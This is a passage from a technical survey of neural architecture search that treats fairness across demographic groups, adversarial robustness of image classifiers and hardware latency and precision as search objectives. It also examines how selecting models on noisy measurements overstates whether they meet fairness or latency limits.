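| SensitiveNets | 3.45 / 2.18 | 3.99 / 2.12 | 3.29 / 2.09 | 9.10 / 3.00 |

On each dataset, the best unmodified network from the search was more accurate and fairer than every hand-designed network with a bias-reduction method applied. All three methods made DPN less accurate and less fair.

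However, the gain over an unmodified DPN is small. With the figures above, DPN has a slightly lower error than the searched network, so neither dominates the other. Most of the paper's appendix gives DPN an error of 3.98% instead, and with that figure the searched network dominates. ArcFace's figure is also uncertain, since the text gives its error on CelebA as 4.35%, not 11.30%.

Dooley and colleagues highlight the disparity of 0.03 that they got by combining network 000 with label flipping. But label flipping roughly quadrupled the error of network 680 and more than doubled its disparity, so it isn't a dependable way to reduce disparity.

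They also tested the networks on datasets not used in the search. On six of them, the searched networks were more accurate than the hand-designed ones, for instance 80.0% against 71.9% for the best DPN on AgeDB, which covers a wide range of ages. Fairness also carried over to some extent, although the search had considered only gender. On a dataset with race labels, the searched networks were on the Pareto front for all five fairness measures tested. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 18.8 points for the searched network trained on VGGFace2, which is smaller than the 22.5 points for the most accurate DPN but still far from fair.

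This may be partly because the searched network stores less information about gender. A simple classifier could predict gender from the network's last layer with 70% accuracy, compared with 86% to 91% for the DPNs.

These results are several years old, and more recent work has turned to small devices. *FairCompressAgent* (2026) uses AI agents to compress networks to run on reconfigurable chips while taking fairness into account. *MoENAS* (2025) includes fairness and robustness as objectives or constraints in an architecture search. It is based on the premise that making networks deeper and wider raises accuracy but widens disparities, so it enlarges networks by adding specialized subnetworks instead. Dooley and colleagues had found no significant correlation between the number of parameters and any of their fairness measures, so the effect of size may depend on the task.

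### Separating architecture from training

A network found by search may be fair because of its architecture, the way the search trained it, or both. *Data-Algorithm-Architecture Co-Optimization for Fair Neural Networks on Skin Lesion Dataset* (Sheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives enough detail to distinguish these causes. Its system, BiaslessNAS, designs networks that diagnose five skin diseases from photographs. Most of the photographs show light skin, and the published accuracies imply that only about 1% of the images used for evaluation show dark skin.

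The unfairness score adds up how far the accuracy for each group is from the overall accuracy. The reward is

$$R = \alpha \times \text{accuracy} - \beta \times \text{unfairness}$$

if the network reaches a minimum accuracy, and −1 otherwise. The minimum stops the search from rewarding a network that is equally bad for everyone. BiaslessNAS also chooses what share of each training batch comes from each skin tone, and a fairness-aware loss gives more weight to errors on the group with fewer images in the batch.

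Sheng and colleagues tested these parts in different combinations:

| Version | Accuracy | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, ordinary training | 81.05% | 0.2325 |
| MobileNetV2, fairness-aware loss | 81.34% | 0.2105 |
| MobileNetV2, fairness-aware loss and data balancing | 82.14% | 0.1528 |
| Searched architecture, ordinary training | 84.06% | 0.1755 |
| Searched architecture, fairness-aware loss and data balancing | 84.24% | 0.1514 |

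Architecture search alone reduced unfairness by 25% and raised accuracy by 3 points. The loss and data balancing together reduced unfairness by 34% without changing the architecture. With both in place, the searched architecture added 2.1 points of accuracy but barely improved fairness (0.1514 against 0.1528, a difference much smaller than the variation among the top models). The effects overlap, and in this comparison the loss and data balancing were enough to achieve nearly all of the fairness gain.

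The last network in the table came from a search that weighted accuracy at 0.8 and unfairness at 0.2. With the weights reversed, BiaslessNAS found networks with an average unfairness of 0.0779 and an accuracy of 79.5%. The paper's abstract reports 2.55% higher accuracy and 65.5% better fairness, but these figures come from different searches. The accuracy gain is from the accuracy-weighted search, while the fairness gain is from the fairness-weighted search, whose networks were about 2 points less accurate than the baseline. Sheng and colleagues do not mention a separate test set.

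A fairness term in the training loss may fail when a large network learns its training examples perfectly. The network then makes no errors on them for any group, so the gap in training error is zero, even if the network treats the groups very differently on new data. *AutoBalance* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses an outer loop to adjust the training loss according to fairness on validation data. It sets separate weights and margins for each class or group, then retrains the network with the resulting loss. The whole procedure typically takes four to five times as long as ordinary training.

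### Closing the gap by making people worse off

A smaller gap between groups does not necessarily mean that anyone is better off. Sheng and colleagues' comparison of existing architectures includes an example:

| Network | Accuracy, light skin | Accuracy, dark skin | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 83.0% | 67.2% | 0.1577 |
| MnasNet | 76.5% | 61.0% | 0.1551 |

MnasNet is about 6 points worse for both groups, yet it gets the slightly better fairness score.

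Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, define leveling down as achieving equality by making a group worse off without helping another. Their example is an imaginary cancer-screening system that misses more cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Its designers can first reclassify some Black patients whose risk is uncertain from low risk to high risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. At some point, reclassifying more of them would produce too many false alarms. The designers could still close the remaining gap by reclassifying some white patients from high risk to low risk, but this would only make the system miss more cancers.

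Maximizing accuracy under an equality requirement encourages lowering the better-off group's rate as well as raising the worse-off group's. Changing an uncertain prediction reduces expected accuracy the least, and both groups have uncertain predictions. Changing some in each group therefore often loses less accuracy than closing the gap only by raising the worse-off group's rate, which would require changing more confident predictions. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, the methods narrowed the gap by improving results for one group and worsening them for the other.

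A loss to one group counts as leveling down when the other group gains nothing from it. In the bank example, a cap limits the overall rate of wrongful refusals. If two models operate near that cap, the one that refuses fewer honest older applicants has to refuse more honest younger ones, so the older group gains from the younger group's loss. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that bring the other group no such gain.

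In BiaslessNAS, the accuracy-weighted networks averaged 84.4% accuracy on light skin and 69.2% on dark skin, while the fairness-weighted networks averaged 79.6% and 71.8%. The gap was about half as large in the fairness-weighted networks, but roughly two thirds of that reduction came from a 4.8-point loss on light skin, and the rest came from a 2.6-point gain on dark skin.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with minimum rates, such as requiring screening to catch at least a certain share of cancers in every group. In a search, each group's minimum would be a hard constraint, and worsening results for the better-served group would not help a model meet it. They accept that leveling up can reduce overall accuracy more than equalizing the groups at an intermediate rate.

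A multi-objective search could also use each group's accuracy as a separate objective, instead of overall accuracy and the accuracy gap between groups. ResNet34 would then dominate MnasNet, which is less accurate for every group, and the search would discard MnasNet. Both kinds of BiaslessNAS network would remain, since each is more accurate for one group.

Some organizations may have to use equality. Perrone and colleagues point out that laws and regulations may prescribe a fairness measure or an acceptable range, such as the American "80% rule" on selection rates. Even then, a search can report the rates for each group so people can see how it closed the gap between them.

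### Which groups, and which definition

A fairness measure can detect disparities only between the groups it compares. In *FairPilot*, Di Carlo, Nezami and colleagues (2023) demonstrated their model-selection tool by predicting which American students would earn a college degree. They merged five racial categories into two, with Black, Hispanic and multiracial students in one and Asian and white students in the other. If a model gave favorable predictions to 30% of Black students and 50% of Hispanic students, and the two groups were equally large, their combined rate would be 40%. The measure would miss the 20-point difference between them.

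Checking gender and race separately can also miss unfairness to subgroups defined by both. For example, given equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, a model might approve all the Black men and white women and reject everyone else. It would approve half of the applicants of each gender and each race, so it would satisfy statistical parity for both.

A search can include more groups. Cruz and colleagues' ratio works with any number of them because it compares the best-treated group with the worst-treated. Perrone and colleagues' search accepts several limits at once. Dooley and colleagues' results on race and age suggest that optimizing for one attribute can help with others, though this isn't guaranteed. However, the measured gaps are less reliable when groups are smaller.

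Choosing the definition of fairness is harder to automate. *Can Fairness be Automated?* (2023) gives guidelines for fairness in automated machine learning. Perrone and colleagues, who built an automated method, say that a person should choose the definition. Di Carlo and colleagues count more than 21 definitions, which often conflict, and doubt that a data scientist could combine them into one formula. In the loan example, someone who thinks credit should go to those who will repay would favor model E. Someone who thinks group 2's lower repayment rate results from past discrimination might favor F. The models' accuracy and fairness scores can't settle that disagreement.

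A search can help people choose a fairness definition and a trade-off between objectives. FairPilot plots a separate Pareto front for each fairness definition and lets users check how a model on one front scores on the others. When there is no reason to prefer a particular trade-off, Cruz and colleagues recommend showing all the Pareto-optimal models and letting the model's stakeholders choose.

The definition of fairness can change how networks for the same task rank. When Dooley and colleagues compared three search methods on VGGFace2, SMAC's network had 96.3% accuracy and the lowest rank disparity, 0.23, while NSGA-II's had 86.8% accuracy and a disparity of 0.60. But NSGA-II's network looked fairer on a measure based on the ratio between men's and women's error rates, at 0.49 against 0.58 (lower is better). When both groups have high error rates, even a large difference between those rates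 can produce a modest ratio.

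## Adversarial robustness as a search objective

Researchers largely agree on what adversarial robustness means, but they can only estimate it, whereas they can calculate any of the competing fairness formulas on a given dataset. The estimate depends on how hard they try to break the network, so a search that relies on a weak attack may pick a network that only looks robust.

### Measuring robust accuracy

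An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network get it wrong. The perturbation budget, written ε, limits the size of the alteration. A common budget for images is 8/255, which lets an attacker change each of a pixel's color values by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack within the budget. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on unaltered images.

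Strictly, an image should count as correct only if no permitted alteration fools the network. Nobody can try them all, so researchers use algorithms that look for a harmful one. The simplest, FGSM, takes a single step:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \; \text{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

J is the network's loss on image x, so this moves every color value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. PGD takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. APGD also adjusts its step size as it runs. Square Attack tries random changes and uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with Square Attack and a fourth method.

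When an attack fails, the image may be safe, or the attack may not have been good enough. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, give an example with ordinary image classifiers and a budget of only 1/255. These are averages for the same set of networks on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Work per image | Accuracy |
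|---|---|---|
| None | none | 94.7% |
| Square Attack | up to 5,000 tries | 69.6% |
| FGSM | 1 step | 64.0% |
| PGD | 40 steps | 41.2% |
| APGD | 100 steps | 18.7% |

These networks withstand FGSM on 64% of images but APGD on only 19%, so testing them with FGSM alone would overstate their robustness.

A search has to score hundreds or thousands of candidates, so it needs an attack that takes little compute. Such an attack is good enough if it ranks the candidates correctly, even if all the scores are too high. Claims about a finished network's robustness depend on the score itself being accurate, which requires a strong attack.

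The standard defense is adversarial training, which attacks the training images as it goes and fits the weights to the altered versions:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(y, M(x';\theta))\Big]$$

The inner maximization is the attack on network M, and the outer minimization is ordinary gradient descent on its weights θ. With the common choice of seven PGD steps per batch, adversarial training takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

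### Dense cells and direct connections

In *When NAS Meets Robustness*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019) looked for design patterns that correlate with robustness. Training a thousand networks adversarially would have taken too long, so they trained one large network containing all the candidates, as TuNAS did. For each batch of images, they switched off a random selection of connections, attacked the smaller network that remained, and updated its weights. They then drew 1,000 of these smaller networks at random, trained each one adversarially for three more epochs, and measured its accuracy under PGD.

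The average was 50.3%, but many networks did far worse. Each network repeats a small block, or cell, with 14 possible connections. A connection can carry a convolution (a filter that slides over the image), a plain copy of its input, both, or neither. Guo and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to separate the 300 most robust networks from the 300 least robust, using the cell's 28 yes-or-no choices (two per connection) as inputs. It labeled 98.7% of the same 600 networks correctly. Nearly all its weights were positive, so adding almost any connection made a network more likely to belong to the robust group.

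This partly reflects size, since extra convolutions add parameters, and larger networks of the same family tend to be more robust. Guo and colleagues therefore also compared networks with similar numbers of convolutions. In small and medium networks, robust accuracy was higher when more of the convolutions were on direct connections, which link one step of the cell to the next, than on connections that skip ahead. The pattern was not obvious in large networks.

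They also searched a much larger set of networks in which every cell could be different. To discard poor candidates early, they measured how much an attack changed the relationship between a cell's input and output. In a sample of 50 networks, those with smaller changes in the deeper cells tended to have a smaller gap between clean and robust accuracy.

Finally, they compared networks that followed these patterns, which they named RobNets, with hand-designed ones. All had the same adversarial training, and the attacks used a budget of 8/255:

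| Network | Parameters | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2M | 78.4% | 49.8% | 45.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5M | 86.4% | 53.6% | 46.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.0M | 82.7% | 54.1% | 47.5% |
| RobNet-large | 6.9M | 78.6% | 55.0% | 49.2% |
| RobNet-free | 5.5M | 82.8% | 58.4% | 52.6% |

RobNet-free, from the larger search, is 5.1 points more robust than DenseNet-121, with about the same clean accuracy and fewer parameters. Both networks were trained the same way, so the architecture probably accounts for most of the difference, but with only one figure per network, it is unclear how much is due to chance. On other data, RobNet-free's advantage over ResNet-18 was 9.5 points for photographs of house numbers but only 1.9 for CIFAR-100.

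The comparison is with hand-designed networks, so it can't show whether robustness had to be part of the score. A search on clean accuracy alone might have found equally robust networks.

### Two measurements of a whole search space

Two later studies can settle this for one set of candidates because they measured every network in it. The cell has six connections with five options each, which gives 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 combinations, of which 6,466 are distinct networks. Jung and colleagues tested all 6,466 against adversarial attacks after ordinary training. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, adversarially trained all of them three times on each of three datasets, which took about 107,000 GPU hours.

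Robustness varied widely in both studies. With adversarial training and a budget of 3/255, accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-10 ranged from roughly 40% to 70%. Jung and colleagues compared 408 networks that had ordinary training and the same number of parameters. Robust accuracy, averaged over several attacks and budgets, ranged from 21% to 40%, and size can't explain any of that variation. Most of the top 20 networks placed one convolution after another, which fits what Guo and colleagues found about direct connections.

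Wu and colleagues also calculated how closely different measures agree on the order of the networks. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. These are the figures for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

| Rankings compared | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy and FGSM | 0.891 | 0.989 |
| Clean accuracy and PGD | 0.322 | 0.985 |
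| FGSM and PGD | 0.487 | 0.998 |

With ordinary training, neither clean accuracy nor FGSM accuracy predicts well which networks will withstand PGD. One likely reason is that these networks have so little accuracy left at 8/255 that small differences determine their ranking. With adversarial training, the rankings by clean, FGSM and PGD accuracy are almost the same, so a search can safely use FGSM, which takes less compute than PGD. However, the rankings agree less among the top networks, which matter most to a search.

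Clean accuracy after ordinary training also has a correlation of 0.970 with PGD accuracy after adversarial training, compared with only 0.382 for PGD accuracy after ordinary training. If the final network will be trained adversarially, clean accuracy is therefore a better criterion than PGD accuracy for choosing among candidates that have had only ordinary training.

### Searching with and without a robustness score

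Both studies ran searches on their recorded results. The table shows average results over 100 runs of local search, which repeatedly tries small changes to the best architecture so far. The attack in the last column is APGD for ordinary training and 20-step PGD for adversarial training.

| Training and budget | Score used | Clean | FGSM | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1/255 | Clean accuracy | 94.7% | 64.0% | 18.7% |
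| | FGSM | 93.9% | 69.1% | 23.2% |
| | *Best available* | 94.7% | 69.2% | 54.0% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | Clean accuracy | 79.6% | 53.3% | 47.8% |
| | PGD | 79.4% | 53.5% | 48.1% |
| | *Best available* | 79.4% | 53.7% | 48.2% |

With ordinary training, scoring networks on FGSM accuracy instead of clean accuracy raised FGSM accuracy by about 5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8. Most of the gain held under APGD, a stronger attack, where accuracy rose by 4.4 points. The search came within 0.2 points of the best possible FGSM result but fell 31 points short of the best APGD result. Some of that shortfall may reflect a trade-off with clean accuracy, since the best figures in this part of the table can come from different networks.

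With adversarial training, scoring on PGD accuracy instead of clean accuracy raised robust accuracy by 0.3 points, to 48.1% under PGD, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points. Scoring on FGSM accuracy also gave 48.1% under PGD. The search method made more difference than the score. Random search reached 47.0% robust accuracy when scoring on clean accuracy and 47.1% when scoring on PGD accuracy.

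Some methods avoid measuring each candidate's robust accuracy. KNAS, which scores untrained networks using 50 attacked images, reached 47.2%, about the same as random search. AdvRush, which is designed to find robust networks by favoring architectures whose loss changes smoothly around each image, reached only 33.0%. This low result may be due more to the particular set of candidates than to AdvRush itself, because DARTS, the gradient-based search it builds on, did even worse, at 21.3%. Jung and colleagues had also found that measures of smoothness track robustness at small budgets but not at larger ones, at least for networks trained in the ordinary way.

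### What architecture adds to adversarial training

Because the two studies cover the same architectures, comparing them shows how much adversarial training contributes. The best architecture's accuracy, averaged over FGSM and PGD at budgets of 3/255 and 8/255, was about 30% with ordinary training and about 60% with adversarial training. Once every candidate had adversarial training, adding robustness to the score gained only a fraction of a point. A very poor architecture can still lose as much accuracy as adversarial training gains, but a search on clean accuracy already avoids most such architectures.

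Adversarial training has a much larger effect on clean accuracy than any of these search choices. The clean-accuracy searches in the table found networks with 94.7% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 79.6% after adversarial training. Some of the difference may come from shorter training, since the adversarial runs lasted 50 epochs and the ordinary ones 200.

These results seem to conflict with those of Dushatskiy and colleagues, whose population-based search badly damaged robustness when it selected on accuracy alone. The difference probably arises because their search could adjust the weight of the loss term for attacked images, and a low weight helps clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues gave every candidate the same adversarial training, so a search on clean accuracy could not drop it. Whether the score needs to include robustness therefore depends a good deal on whether the search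 controls the training.

Both benchmarks use small convolutional networks. Wu and colleagues list the absence of vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, as a limitation. The gain from a robustness score could well be larger among more varied designs.

### Testing the winners with a stronger attack

To test directly whether a gain is real, one would train a searched network and a comparable unsearched one in the same way, then measure the gap between them under both AutoAttack and the attack that guided the search. Guo and colleagues could not do this because their paper predates AutoAttack. In their results, moving from FGSM to 100-step PGD widened RobNet-free's lead over DenseNet-121 from 4.2 to 5.1 points and narrowed its lead over ResNet-18 from 8.6 to 7.5. It is reassuring that both leads persisted, but PGD still depends on gradients.

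Some networks resist gradient-based attacks only because their gradients point in directions that don't help the attacker, and other methods can still easily find harmful changes to the input. One warning sign is that an attack without gradients lowers accuracy more than an attack with them. Wu and colleagues checked the most robust network at each of five levels of sparsity. Only the sparsest, with four of its six connections removed, showed this sign, with 44.3% accuracy under the gradient-free Square Attack and 45.3% under the gradient-based PGD. They concluded that the architectures did not have this problem.

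*A³D* (2022) comes closer to the direct test, using a strong attack that was itself found by automated search. Random search found a network with 41.6% accuracy under this attack when it used FGSM as the score, and one with 49.4% when it used the strong attack. Scoring with FGSM therefore lowered accuracy by almost 8 points, a much larger difference than the choice between FGSM and PGD made in Wu and colleagues' benchmark.

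Changing the attack can reverse which networks appear more robust. *On Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compared searched and hand-designed networks without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the searched networks were clearly more robust under FGSM but clearly less robust under PGD and APGD. On ImageNet, the hand-designed networks were more robust under every attack.

*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports that a redesigned residual network, RobustResNet-A1, was 1.5 points more robust than AdvRush's network under AutoAttack, with 1.7 times fewer parameters. This shows that other approaches to design could do better than a search aimed at robustness, but not how much of AdvRush's gain over an unsearched network remains under AutoAttack.

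Varying the attack during the search can reduce the risk. *Evolving Robust Neural Architectures to Defend from Adversarial Attacks* (2019) warns that scoring at a single budget may produce networks that are robust only at that budget, so it uses several attacks and budgets. To save time, it stores images that fooled earlier networks and tries them on each new candidate, since they often fool other networks too. *Robust Neural Architecture Search* (2023) saves time by replacing attacked images with noisy ones during the search, which is riskier because random noise is a much weaker test than a worst-case attack.

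### Adding hardware cost

Robustness and hardware cost can pull against each other, since larger networks of the same family tend to be more robust. Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri (2026), in *HERCULES*, survey searches that consider both. Three of these deal with adversarial attack. NADAR adds layers to an existing network to make it more robust while limiting the number of operations. ANAS adjusts the width of each layer. RoHNAS uses NSGA-II to trade accuracy and robustness against energy, memory and latency. The survey gives these results for CIFAR-10:

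| Search | Hardware cost in the score | Clean | Robust | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NADAR | Operations | 86.2% | 53.4% | PGD, 20 steps |
| ANAS | Operations | 82.4% | 51.5% | PGD |
| RoHNAS | Energy, memory, latency | not given | 86.1% | "adversarial noise" |

RoHNAS's 86.1% is so far above the other results that it was probably measured against a much weaker attack, so it isn't good evidence that RoHNAS found the most robust network. The survey lists no AutoAttack result for any of the three.

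NADAR's network has 50.6 million parameters, about nine times as many as RobNet-free. In Guo and colleagues' tests, RobNet-free reached 52.7% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. NADAR's network is 3.4 percentage points more accurate on clean images, and the two papers may have trained their networks differently, but a limit on operations evidently doesn't guarantee a small network.

Gambella and colleagues argue that robustness requires a lot of hardware resources. As evidence, they cite a 5-point gain in robustness from using WideResNet-28-10 instead of the much smaller ResNet-18. In Guo and colleagues' table, that gain is only 1.8 points under 100-step PGD. RobNet-free, which has half as many parameters as ResNet-18, is more robust than both, so a better arrangement of connections can improve robustness more than a larger network does.

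Some searches use "robustness" to mean something other than resistance to attack. The survey includes MoENAS, the 2025 search mentioned in the section on fairness, for its robustness across skin tones and lighting. Other searches look for networks that keep working on analog memory chips, whose stored weights drift over time. Gambella and colleagues point out that robustness to this hardware noise does not imply robustness to attack, so they recommend scoring the two separately and, where necessary, setting a minimum for each.

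They propose, but have not run, a search that combines these, with a minimum for accuracy, a minimum for each kind of robustness, a maximum for each measure of hardware use, and an objective for learning new tasks over time. They list the computation needed to attack every candidate at full strength as one obstacle, and suggest training a model to predict robustness instead. For adversarially trained candidates like those in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, FGSM already ranks networks almost exactly as PGD does, so a predictor would have to use very little computation to be worthwhile.

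## Whether a criterion still holds when it is measured again

A search chooses models using its own measurements, which contain errors. It may count operations or add up stored timings instead of running each network on the device, and it estimates accuracy or fairness from a limited sample of data. A search that keeps the models with the best scores tends to keep those whose errors happen to be favorable. A model can therefore meet a limit during the search and exceed it when measured again, even if the search never accepted a violation in exchange for accuracy.

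### Operation counts and running time

A program can count a network's operations without running it, so some searches limit the count instead of the latency. Figures from *MnasNet*, all timed on one processor core of a Pixel 1 phone, show when this works:

| Network | Operations (millions) | Latency | Latency per 100 million operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 300 | 75 ms | 25.0 ms |
| MnasNet-A1 | 312 | 78 ms | 25.0 ms |
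| MnasNet-A3 | 403 | 103 ms | 25.6 ms |
| MobileNetV2, widened | 585 | 143 ms | 24.4 ms |
| MobileNetV1 | 575 | 113 ms | 19.7 ms |
| NASNet-A | 564 | 183 ms | 32.4 ms |
| AmoebaNet-A | 555 | 190 ms | 34.2 ms |

MobileNetV1 and NASNet-A need almost the same number of operations, but NASNet-A takes 62% longer. A search with a limit of 570 million operations would accept NASNet-A and reject MobileNetV1.

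The first four networks have similar building blocks, and for them the operation count predicts latency to within a few percent. It fails for networks built differently, such as NASNet-A and AmoebaNet-A, which split their work among many small operations. The phone probably spends extra time storing and combining the results, and the count leaves out that time. An engineer may find that the proxy works well on familiar networks, then run a search that explores unfamiliar ones, where it may fail.

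The 2026 search by Brandimarte and colleagues uses a proxy of this kind. Its latency formula multiplies each layer's parameter count by the number of image positions where the layer is applied and by the number of bits per weight. This is essentially an operation count, reduced for low precision. They did not calibrate it to any device, but they point out that it rises whenever a network gets deeper, wider or more precise. That is enough to test a search method, which was their purpose, but it does not show that a network within their 0.3 ms limit would run in 0.3 ms on a real chip.

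### Lookup tables and latency predictors

Timing every candidate on the device avoids this problem but keeps the device busy throughout the search. A lookup table takes less device time. Engineers time each kind of layer once at each size, and the search adds up the stored times. If a network's three layers take 4, 6 and 9 ms on their own, the estimate is 19 ms. The actual time may be lower if the device merges two layers into one step, or higher if a layer has to wait for data from memory.

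A learned predictor can account for some of these interactions. Engineers time a sample of complete networks, perhaps a thousand, and train a small model to predict latency from a description of the architecture. The predictor is least reliable for networks unlike those in the sample.

The predictors described earlier were typically off by less than a millisecond, but even a small error can put a network over a latency limit. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.41 ms, the typical error of Huai and colleagues' predictor. A network predicted to take exactly 20 ms then has an even chance of taking longer. To be 95% sure of staying under 20 ms, an engineer would have to choose a network predicted to take at most 19.3 ms. Even this margin may be too small for a network chosen by a search, because the search tends to select networks whose latency the predictor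 underestimates.

A table or predictor built for one device may also rank networks wrongly for another. Suppose one type of layer takes 4 ms on an old phone and 2 ms on a new one, while another takes 3 ms on both. A network with five layers of the first type takes 20 ms on the old phone and 10 ms on the new one, and a network with six of the second type takes 18 ms on both. The second network is faster on the old phone but much slower on the new one, so no single conversion factor could adapt the old phone's table to the new phone. Luo and Liu avoided this problem by training a separate predictor for each device.

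Latency measurements on real phones also vary by several milliseconds, as the two published figures for MnasNet-A1 showed. A developer with a strict latency limit therefore needs a margin for this variation as well as for the predictor's error.

### Accuracy on low-precision hardware

Moving a network to another device can change its accuracy as well as its speed. Networks are usually trained with 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven significant digits, but many small chips run them with 16-bit numbers, which keep about three. Thind, Katturu and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Aligned Low-Precision Neural Architecture Search for Spaceborne Edge AI*, studied how this loss of precision affects a search. The networks in their search mark ships in satellite images and were meant to run on the Myriad X, a low-power Intel chip of the kind that could process images on board a satellite.

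They measured accuracy by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class of pixel, intersection over union is the area where the prediction and the correct answer agree, divided by the area that either covers. mIoU is the average over all classes, and a perfect score is 1. They ran an evolutionary search with a population of 16 for ten generations. Its fitness function combined mIoU and images processed per second, both measured on the chip.

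One network with 95,791 parameters scored 0.85 on the graphics processor used for training, but 0.78 on the chip after conversion to 16 bits. If the mission had required a score of 0.80, the network would have failed to meet that requirement in orbit despite meeting it on the ground.

Thind and colleagues then trained the same network for another ten epochs with 16-bit rounding, so that its weights could adapt to it. The network rounded its values whenever it processed an image, but gradient descent calculated the updates as though no rounding had happened. The exact gradient of a rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so it would give no direction for improvement. After this training, the score on the chip rose to 0.826, recovering about two thirds of the loss.

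Both scores are for the same architecture, so the improvement from 0.78 to 0.826 comes from training rather than a better design. Some of it may come from longer training, since the network had trained for only ten epochs before. A comparison with ten more epochs at full precision would have settled this. The evidence is also limited to one chip and one dataset.

Networks with more parameters tended to lose more accuracy on the chip, so ranking candidates by their accuracy on the graphics processor could favor the wrong ones. A search can reduce this risk without a chip by imitating low precision. Brandimarte and colleagues let their search choose 4 or 8 bits for each block of layers, and they round the trained weights to that precision before measuring accuracy. If they didn't round the weights, choosing 4 bits would improve the estimated latency and memory use but leave the measured accuracy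 unchanged.

### How selection favors lucky measurements

A limit on fairness or accuracy adds another source of error, because a search can only estimate these quantities from a sample. Suppose a bank requires the gap in approval rates between two groups to be at most 5 percentage points, and a candidate model should fail because its true gap is 5.5 points. The bank measures the gap with a standard error of 1 point, meaning that measurements on different samples would have a standard deviation of 1 point. If approval rates are near 50%, this takes about 5,000 people in each group. The model passes whenever its measured gap is at least half a point too low, which happens 31% of the time.

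Suppose the search produces 20 models, each with a true gap of 5.5 points and an independent measurement error. The chance that all of them fail is 0.69<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.06%, so at least one passes with probability 99.9%. On average, six pass. Their measured gaps average 4.4 points, so they don't look borderline. If the bank measured one of these models again on new people, the model would fail 69% of the time.

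Collecting more data helps less than one might expect. With four times as many people, the standard error falls to half a point and each model's chance of passing falls to 16%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 models passes is still 97%.

The errors are rarely independent, because a search usually measures all its candidates on the same people. A sample that makes one model look fair will probably do the same for similar models. If the errors were identical, all 20 models would pass or fail together, and the chance of a wrong pass would be 31%. Most real searches are probably somewhere between independent and identical errors.

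Preferring accuracy can make this problem worse. If models with larger gaps are also more accurate, the most accurate model that passes likely exceeds the limit and passed because of a lucky measurement. *Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2016 warning by Hernández-Lobato and colleagues that the best model observed to be feasible might not be feasible in practice. Hernández-Lobato's team measured each final recommendation several times and scored any classifier that broke the limit as if it had got every example wrong.

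### Models that leave the Pareto front

Feurer and colleagues are mainly concerned with searches that return a whole Pareto front. A model that no other model dominates on validation data may be dominated on test data. This can happen if at least one objective depends on the data, as accuracy and fairness do but model size does not.

Dushatskiy and colleagues drop the models that are dominated on test data before calculating the hypervolume on that data. Feurer and colleagues object that this makes the result too optimistic, because someone choosing from the validation front can't know which models to avoid. They also object that a search method could exploit the procedure by returning many models, since the bad ones would be removed using the test data.

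They propose calculating two hypervolumes instead. The optimistic front keeps the returned models that no other returned model dominates on test data. The pessimistic front keeps those that do not dominate any other, so when one model beats another, it keeps the worse one. Suppose a search returns three models with these test results (the figures are invented):

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
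| G | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| H | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| J | 0.7 | 0.6 |

J dominates H, so the optimistic front is G and J. Its hypervolume, measured from zero precision and zero recall, is 0.48. The pessimistic front is G and H, with a hypervolume of 0.39. Feurer and colleagues call the difference, here 0.09, the approximation gap. If the gap is zero, all the models are still on the front.

They tested this on records of 1,000 loan applicants, with 200 set aside for validation and 200 for testing. They tuned two kinds of model, random forests and linear models, by random search for precision and recall:

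| Hypervolume after trying | 50 settings | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, validation | 0.566 | 0.636 | 0.643 | 0.656 |
| Random forest, test | 0.565–0.583 | 0.597–0.613 | 0.606–0.627 | 0.572–0.638 |
| Linear model, validation | 0.580 | 0.594 | 0.633 | 0.634 |
| Linear model, test | 0.597–0.599 | 0.563–0.580 | 0.586–0.599 | 0.564–0.592 |

Each test range runs from the pessimistic to the optimistic hypervolume. The largest gap, for the random forest after 500 settings, is 0.066, about 10% of the optimistic value. Going from 200 to 500 settings raised the random forest's validation hypervolume by 0.014 but lowered its pessimistic test hypervolume by 0.034. For the linear model, both test hypervolumes were lower after 500 settings than after 50, although the validation hypervolume rose by 0.054. The extra search only found models that suited those 200 validation records.

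The protocol can also compare two methods. One is clearly ahead if its pessimistic hypervolume exceeds the other's optimistic one. By this rule, the linear model is ahead after 50 settings, the random forest is ahead after 200, and the result after 500 is undecided. (Feurer and colleagues also call the result after 100 undecided, but their own figures put the forest ahead.)

These gaps are probably larger than in most searches, because Feurer and colleagues deliberately chose a small dataset on which results vary a lot. Only about 60 of the 200 test records belong to the class that recall measures, so a recall near 50% has a standard error of more than six points. The researchers had not yet measured the gap on a range of datasets.

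### Testing each model against the limit

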